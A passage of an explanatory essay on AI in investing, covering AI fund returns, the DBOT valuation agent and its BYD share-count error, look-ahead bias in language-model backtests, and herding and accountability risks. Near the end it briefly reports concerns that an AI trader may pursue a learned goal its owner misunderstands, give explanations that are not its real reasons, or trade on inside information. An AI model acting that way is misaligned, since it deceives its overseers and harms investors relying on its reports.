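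There are more data, and more disagreement, on machine-run funds as a group. Bloomberg's figures, reproduced by Best Practice AI, show thirteen AI funds gaining an average of 10.6% a year in the six years to 2016, better than hedge funds generally but worse than the stock market. Over about 15 years from December 2009, an index of AI hedge funds kept by the data firm Eurekahedge also trailed the market, returning 9.8% a year against 13.7% for the S&P 500, according to Financial News' *Some hedge funds thought AI would help them beat the market*. At those rates, $100 would grow in 15 years to about $410 in the AI funds and $690 in the S&P 500. A fund with much lower volatility might still be worth owning, so annual returns alone aren't enough to judge these funds.

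Aurum's *Quant strategy analytics pack 2025* reports risk as well as return, for the five years from 2021 to 2025:

| Type of fund | Return a year | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quant, several strategies | 13.31% | 4.58% | 2.02 |
| Quant, equity market neutral | 9.23% | 3.94% | 1.41 |
| Quant, managed futures | 4.05% | 8.13% | 0.11 |
| All hedge funds | 7.54% | 3.74% | 1.06 |
| Global shares | 10.49% | 14.38% | 0.53 |

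Market-neutral funds balance shares they own against shares they have sold short, so a general rise or fall in the market has little effect on them. AQT trades futures, so it is closest to managed futures, the weakest group in the table. Managed futures had one excellent year, 2022, when they gained 15% while global shares lost 19%, and many investors hold them for years like that.

They have also done well in 2026. Managed futures funds gained 14.34% through September, and quant funds 7.7%, according to Institutional Investor's *Systematic Hedge Funds Deliver Near-Record Returns in September*. Many funds did much worse in October. The market-neutral index from the research firm PivotalPath lost 2.48% in its worst October on record, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*.

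Averages hide large differences between funds. Quantedge gained 7.2% that month and was up 60% for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026). But Chinese quant funds lost all their 2026 gains, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026).

None of these groups consists only of autonomous trading systems. Quant funds may use simple formulas, and people may approve the trades. The label "AI fund" is even looser. The research summarised in NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* counts a quantitative fund as AI-driven if its strategy description mentions AI techniques. *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), from the European regulator ESMA, found that funds promoting their use of AI had performed neither significantly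 better nor significantly worse than others.

Whether AI funds outperform hedge funds as a whole can depend on which funds and dates are compared. In 2019, Opalesque compared figures from two databases. Preqin's AI funds had returned 26.96% over three years, against 23.87% for all hedge funds. Eurekahedge's AI funds had returned 2.77% in the first seven months of 2019, against 6.36% for all hedge funds. An analyst at Eurekahedge warned in IR Magazine's *AI-led hedge funds struggle for performance* (2019) that its AI index had only about 30 members, so a few extreme results could sway it.

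Omitting failed funds is another source of error. Suppose 100 funds have no edge, and their returns average zero with a standard deviation of 10%. If the worst 20 close and a database drops them, the remaining 80 show an average gain of 3.5%. Aurum keeps closed funds in its database to avoid this, according to its *Hedge Fund Data Engine*. Keeping them does not correct for managers who start reporting only after a good run.

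### When to switch a program off

Dhar told the NYU Center for Data Science that the central issue in automating decisions is trust, and whether a person is willing to hand over control of strategies and decisions. His public advice is mostly about making that choice beforehand, by testing the system and learning what range of results to expect. He has said much less about what to do once a trusted system starts losing money.

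Losing years are a poor guide to whether a strategy still works. If annual returns are normally distributed and we ignore interest on cash, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.7 loses money in 24% of years. Over ten years, it has a 94% chance of at least one losing year and a 37% chance of two in a row. A strategy with no edge left loses money in half of all years. An owner who was 80% sure that a strategy worked should therefore still be 66% sure after one losing year and 48% sure after two.

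Waiting for a really bad year doesn't help much in detecting a failed strategy. Suppose the strategy earns 7% in an average year, with a volatility of 10%, and the owner resolves to stop it after any annual loss of more than 13%. A working strategy would hit that limit about once in 43 years, but a strategy with no edge would hit it only about once in ten. Stopping after smaller losses would catch failures sooner but would also shut down many working strategies, and each year out of a working strategy costs an expected 7%.

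People also tend to override machines for the wrong reasons. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* describes research by Dietvorst and Bharti on people's reluctance to use algorithms even when the algorithms forecast better than humans. The owner of a losing fund is under more pressure than most to step in, and can always find a reason to believe the market has changed.

Sometimes it really has changed, and a person may know this before it appears in the returns. A faulty data feed or a new rule that removes the source of the profit is a good reason to stop trading, whether the program is winning or losing. Anyone who understood the regulatory change that ended Dhar's high-frequency program could have stopped the program at once, without waiting for enough losses to show that it no longer worked.

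## Long-term investing with language models

In 2015 Dhar left long-term investing to people, because the best investments have few precedents for a program to learn from. Ten years later he thought language models had changed this. Dhar and Sedoc (2025), in *DBOT*, argued that a machine could now value companies and recommend investments to hold for months or years. (João Sedoc is a colleague of Dhar's at New York University.)

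Language models have broad knowledge and much of the common sense that expert systems lacked, but Dhar and Sedoc didn't trust a plain chatbot. In early November 2024 they asked ChatGPT to answer yes or no on whether to buy each of five investments for one year: the S&P 500, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Chinese carmaker BYD. It answered yes for all except Nvidia. Minutes later they asked again without requiring a yes or no, and it listed pros and cons. When they pressed for a decision, it reversed its advice on Nvidia and BYD. An investor can't rely on answers like these, or backtest them properly, because there are endless ways to word the question.

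They tried two simple remedies. They trained GPT-4o further on the blog of Aswath Damodaran, an NYU professor known as the "dean of valuation", but its reports had his style without his analysis. "Deep research" tools, which plan and carry out a long web search, did better, but they mostly blended other people's valuations and hardly looked at cash flows.

### How DBOT values a company

DBOT, the "Damodaran Bot", uses language models to choose the inputs to Damodaran's own spreadsheet, which does the arithmetic. Damodaran suited the project because he has published thousands of valuations and explained his method in detail.

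The spreadsheet estimates a company's free cash flow, the cash left after costs, taxes and new investment. Four "value drivers" matter most: revenue growth, operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue), the sales-to-capital ratio (how much extra revenue each dollar of investment brings in) and the cost of capital (the annual return investors require). In simplified form:

free cash flow = revenue × margin × (1 − tax rate) − increase in revenue / sales-to-capital ratio

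Suppose a company's revenue grows from $100 million to $110 million, with a margin of 10%, a tax rate of 25% and a sales-to-capital ratio of 2. It earns $8.25 million after tax and invests $5 million to support its growth, which leaves $3.25 million. If the cost of capital is 9%, that cash is worth 3.25 / 1.09, or $2.98 million, a year earlier. Faster growth isn't always better. If revenue grew to $120 million instead, the company would earn $9 million but have to invest $10 million.

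The spreadsheet does this for ten years and then adds a terminal value for all later years. The terminal value is the eleventh year's free cash flow divided by the difference between the cost of capital and the long-run growth rate. Subtracting debt, adding cash and dividing by the number of shares gives a value per share.

DBOT splits the work among several agents, which are language models with separate instructions and tools. The valuation agent calculates an initial value for the company using its accounts from financial databases. Other agents then vary the value drivers, collect analysts' forecasts and look up similar companies. A news agent reads an article's headline, then its first paragraph, then the whole article, assessing at each stage how much the news matters to the company's value.

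After this first round, a supervising agent compares DBOT's value with the market price and chooses which agent to call next to explain the gap. If the findings change the inputs, DBOT calculates a new value, and the loop continues until the value settles. One risk is that DBOT can shrink a disagreement with the market just by adjusting its assumptions. Finally, separate agents draw charts, draft the report, and check its data, sources and length. The process takes a few minutes, so DBOT could value every company in the S&P 500 in a day.

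### The BYD report

On 4 November 2024 DBOT valued BYD at $420.60 a share and gave the market price as $253.60, which made the stock a clear buy. (The dollar signs are a mistake, because the figures from BYD's accounts are in yuan.)

Most of this value comes from cash flows after the tenth year. DBOT started from revenue of 682 billion yuan and assumed growth of 10% in the first year and 7% a year through the fifth, slowing to 4.37% by the tenth. That implies revenue of about 1,337 billion in year eleven. A margin of 7% gives an operating profit of 94 billion, or 70 billion after tax. BYD would reinvest about half of that, leaving 35 billion in free cash flow. Dividing this cash flow by 4.33%, the gap between the cost of capital and growth, gives a terminal value of 807 billion yuan, worth 346 billion in 2024. The free cash flows of the first ten years add only 41 billion.

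DBOT also tested 40 combinations of growth and margin. These gave values from $417 to $468 a share, a result described in its report as "strong resilience". The range is much too narrow. Raising the long-run margin from 7% to 8% would increase the terminal value by a seventh, adding about $45 a share, but the same change adds only about $13 in DBOT's table.

A worse error comes in the last step, where DBOT divided BYD's estimated equity of 462 billion yuan by 1.098 billion shares. That counts only the shares that trade in Hong Kong, and BYD had about 1.8 billion more in Shenzhen. Dividing by all 2.9 billion gives about 159 yuan a share, well below the market price in either yuan or Hong Kong dollars, so the report should have advised selling. Other figures in the report also show that the share count is wrong. Combined with the market price and the earnings multiple that DBOT quotes, that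 share count implies that BYD earned less than 30 billion yuan before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. But the report puts operating profit at about 40 billion, even though that figure should be lower because depreciation and amortisation have been subtracted.

Dhar and Sedoc wrote that they had found no errors in the report and that BYD's stock had since risen considerably. However, the report contained an arithmetic mistake, and the stock's rise alone proves little about the method.

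Dhar and Sedoc were also encouraged that DBOT's valuations barely changed over a month, even as its reports grew more cautious about tariffs. But stable valuations can still be wrong, because a program that uses the wrong share count will make the same mistake every time. The written reports are no more reliable. When they pushed DBOT to write both bullish and bearish reports on BYD, it produced convincing stories from the same numbers. DBOT's advantage over a chatbot is that a reader can check its spreadsheet.

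### The questions DBOT missed

Damodaran judged the BYD report "for the most part, well done" but about twice as long as it needed to be. Asked what was missing, he gave three questions that would have framed his own analysis:

- Will the move to electric cars be as smooth as forecasters predict? Damodaran expected hybrids to make a comeback, which would mean slower growth for BYD than DBOT assumed.
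- What role will the Chinese government play? Beijing can make or break the plans of any large Chinese company.
- Will the market split, with BYD selling cheap cars and Tesla expensive ones? That would put pressure on BYD's margins.

Each question could change a value driver, and Dhar and Sedoc admitted that DBOT couldn't yet generate such questions itself. Damodaran told them that his students struggle with this too. In *The AI Bogeyman is coming*, Damodaran recalls that Dhar phoned him in the spring of 2024 and proposed testing the bot against the best students in his class. That would have been a useful test, but the 2025 paper compares DBOT only with Damodaran. For the near future, Dhar and Sedoc expected an expert to supply the framing questions. In the 2026 interview with Sincere, Dhar said that DBOT works from an investment thesis that the user provides.

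In the same interview, he gave an example of DBOT's valuation differing from Damodaran's. The June 2026 share offering of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, valued the company at $1.77 trillion. Damodaran estimated its value at about $1.2 trillion, and DBOT's estimate was about $600 billion. According to Dhar, the bot found too much uncertainty in SpaceX's AI business, which needs enormous investment for an unclear return, while Damodaran accepted more of the company's own figures.

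DBOT's valuation of SpaceX was not the only low one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that an analyst at the research firm Morningstar valued the company at $780 billion. But DBOT was built to value companies as Damodaran would, and it missed his figure by half. Either it has judgment of its own, which may be better or worse than his, or it copies him poorly, and one case isn't enough to tell which. The comparison may also be unfair, because Damodaran revised his valuation after SpaceX published its prospectus, according to The Intangible Economy's *Full Transcript*, and Dhar didn't say whether DBOT used the same information.

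### Backtesting a model that remembers

To find out whether DBOT's valuations are good, someone has to compare many of them with later returns. Dhar and Sedoc said that DBOT could be backtested like any quantitative strategy, but they reported no backtest. Language models also make backtests unreliable in a way that price-based rules don't. If DBOT valued Nvidia as of 2020, its language model's training data might include what happened to Nvidia afterwards. Researchers call this look-ahead bias.

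Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested how much GPT-5.6 Luna remembered by asking it, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the true returns, where 1 means a perfect ordering. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance.

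Memory can also inflate investment results. In *MemTrial* (2026), language models divided money among asset classes, and five of the six with published training cutoffs did worse than an equal split after those cutoffs. Hiding dates from the models did not remove the advantage they had before their cutoffs. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) tried to weaken the influence of memorised outcomes inside the model. This cut the average in-sample return by 67% in the most affected of five models.

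A model can remember an outcome without using it, so *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests separately whether a model has memorised a company's results and whether that memory affects its forecasts. DBOT's spreadsheet might limit the effect, since a remembered share price can change the valuation only through the value drivers. But a model that has memorised a company's success could choose optimistic drivers without any sign that it had used that memory. Hiding the company's name wouldn't help much either, because DBOT needs a description of the business, which can be enough to identify a company that, for example, launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

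The timing of news and the choice of companies can also leak future information into a test. Wang tested a simple rule of buying after good earnings headlines and selling short after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines to prices by date alone, but lost 0.07% when he allowed trades only after each headline had appeared. He also found that 56 of today's large companies had returned 40% in 2020, against 17% for the S&P 500, simply because a list of today's large companies is a list of past winners. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites an earlier study, FINSABER, in which much of the language models' apparent outperformance disappeared after corrections for both look-ahead bias and this kind of selection.

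The cleanest solution is to test a model only on events after its training data end. That works for a short-term trader but is awkward for DBOT, whose recommendations may take years to prove right or wrong. Dhar and Sedoc designed DBOT to accept better language models as they appeared, but each newer model shortens the period available for a clean test. Models trained only on text from before a chosen date would help, and *MemGuard-Alpha* mentions one such effort, DatedGPT.

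### Language models as traders

Wang took precautions against these leaks in his main experiment. He ran six small and mid-size models through three periods of the US stock market: the 2020 crash and rebound, the falling market of 2022 and most of 2026. Each model could hold up to ten stocks and made decisions once a week. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, the return left after accounting for exposure to the market and to broad styles such as growth stocks. In the median run, those exposures explained 78% of the return. Wang's models' decisions ranked, on average, at the 54th percentile when compared with the same decisions using random stocks from the same sector. A trader with no skill would average the 50th.

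The models were good at following instructions. One rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets reduced the share of a model's portfolio in stocks by 30 percentage points. Wang concluded that the person building the system has to supply the edge. DBOT has a similar design, with Damodaran's method as the possible edge. That method has known weaknesses, since value investors tend to sell big winners too early, as Damodaran did with Nvidia and Facebook.

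Results with real money are also poor. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), T.J. followed hundreds of user-created agents trading cryptocurrency contracts from June to August 2026. As a group, they lost money and did worse than comparable retail traders. About 43% of their positions were at least 3% ahead at some point in the first day, but nearly half of those ended in a loss. T.J. also gave several leading models the same 416 trading situations and couldn't tell whether any made better decisions than the others. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), where agents traded US stocks every hour with simulated money, leading models also often struggled.

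These studies weaken the case for letting a chatbot trade, which Dhar advises against anyway. They are weaker evidence about DBOT, because the agents traded hourly, daily or weekly, and none of the studies tested whether a careful valuation predicts returns over several years.

### Can machines forecast like experts?

Dhar and Sedoc suggested that DBOT might learn to ask better questions by imitating superforecasters, the few people whom the political scientist Philip Tetlock found to be unusually good at predicting events. Superforecasters begin with a base rate. For example, to estimate the chance of a recession next year, they first ask how often recessions have happened in the past century, and only then look at the latest employment figures. Damodaran did something similar when he valued Nvidia in June 2023. He first asked how earlier technologies such as the personal computer and the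 internet had affected investors, and found that they had produced a few big winners and many losers.

AI has improved quickly at forecasting since then. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought language models were close to competing with the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they could not.

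Another Metaculus comparison ended in a statistical tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on a separate test in July 2026.

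So the gap Dhar and Sedoc saw in 2025 has narrowed a lot, at least for answering questions. But the contests supply the questions, so they don't test whether a model can choose them, which DBOT couldn't do. An investor also has to beat other good forecasters, because the share price already reflects what many of them think.

### If everyone uses the same machine

Dhar still doesn't trust AI to choose his investments. He told Sincere that he would consider it only if he had already tested the system's outputs, and would want to see how much its answers changed under a different thesis. He advises people without the time or interest to do research to buy an index fund, such as one that tracks the S&P 500, and "forget about it".

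He also worries about herding. If many investors trust the same AI and act on the same signal, a mistake could cause a much larger shock. Beating the market would then mean knowing when the AI is wrong. He thinks markets are "not even close" to this point.

The economist Raghuram Rajan also suspects that similar behaviour by many AI systems is the greatest danger, and cites as a precedent the 1987 crash, when many funds followed rules to sell as prices fell. But in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, he points out that a variety of models would make coordination harder. To show how much they vary, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" and got three quite different verses. In Wang's trading experiment, though, all five models that traded more than a few times favoured the stocks with the most positive news, even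 though they came from several companies.

Rajan was replying to Brunnermeier (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference that August. Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, worries about what he calls asymmetric understanding, where AI agents can predict how people will act but people can't predict or interpret the agents. In his example, a program trained during decades of falling interest rates might learn simply to hold long-term bonds, and keep holding them after rates began to rise, while its owner believed it was still seeking the best return for the risk.

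In a market full of such agents, people would learn less about a company from its share price, because they couldn't work out what had moved it. When prices fell sharply, people who didn't understand why would be reluctant to buy, and prices could fall further. This would hurt index investors too, since they rely on other people's research to keep prices sensible. Even so, someone with no time for research would probably do better with an index fund than by picking stocks.

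Brunnermeier presents this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. He suggests separate markets for human and AI traders, so that people could keep trading if the machines failed. Rajan doubts that people are much easier to understand than machines, and wants more experience before regulators change the rules. Finance already deals with traders nobody fully understands by requiring them to post collateral and limiting how much they can borrow.

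### Who answers for the losses

Dhar and Sedoc ask who is accountable when an AI investment manager loses a lot of money, trades on inside information without anyone realising, or deliberately moves a price. They also ask whether an investor could sue the AI. Because existing rules assume that people and companies make the decisions, Dhar and Sedoc suggest that regulators may need a new legal category for autonomous AI investors.

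A simpler answer is to make a person approve every large trade and take responsibility for it. Brunnermeier warns that people who have to approve too many decisions stop reading them, and that a person who can't understand a decision approves it blindly, so they can be blamed for a decision they don't really control. Asking the AI to explain itself doesn't solve this, because its explanation may not be the real reason for its decision.

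DBOT should be easier to supervise than most systems, since anyone can recalculate the spreadsheet that produces its valuations. But its creators read the BYD report and didn't notice that the share count was wrong. An ordinary investor would be even less likely to catch the error.
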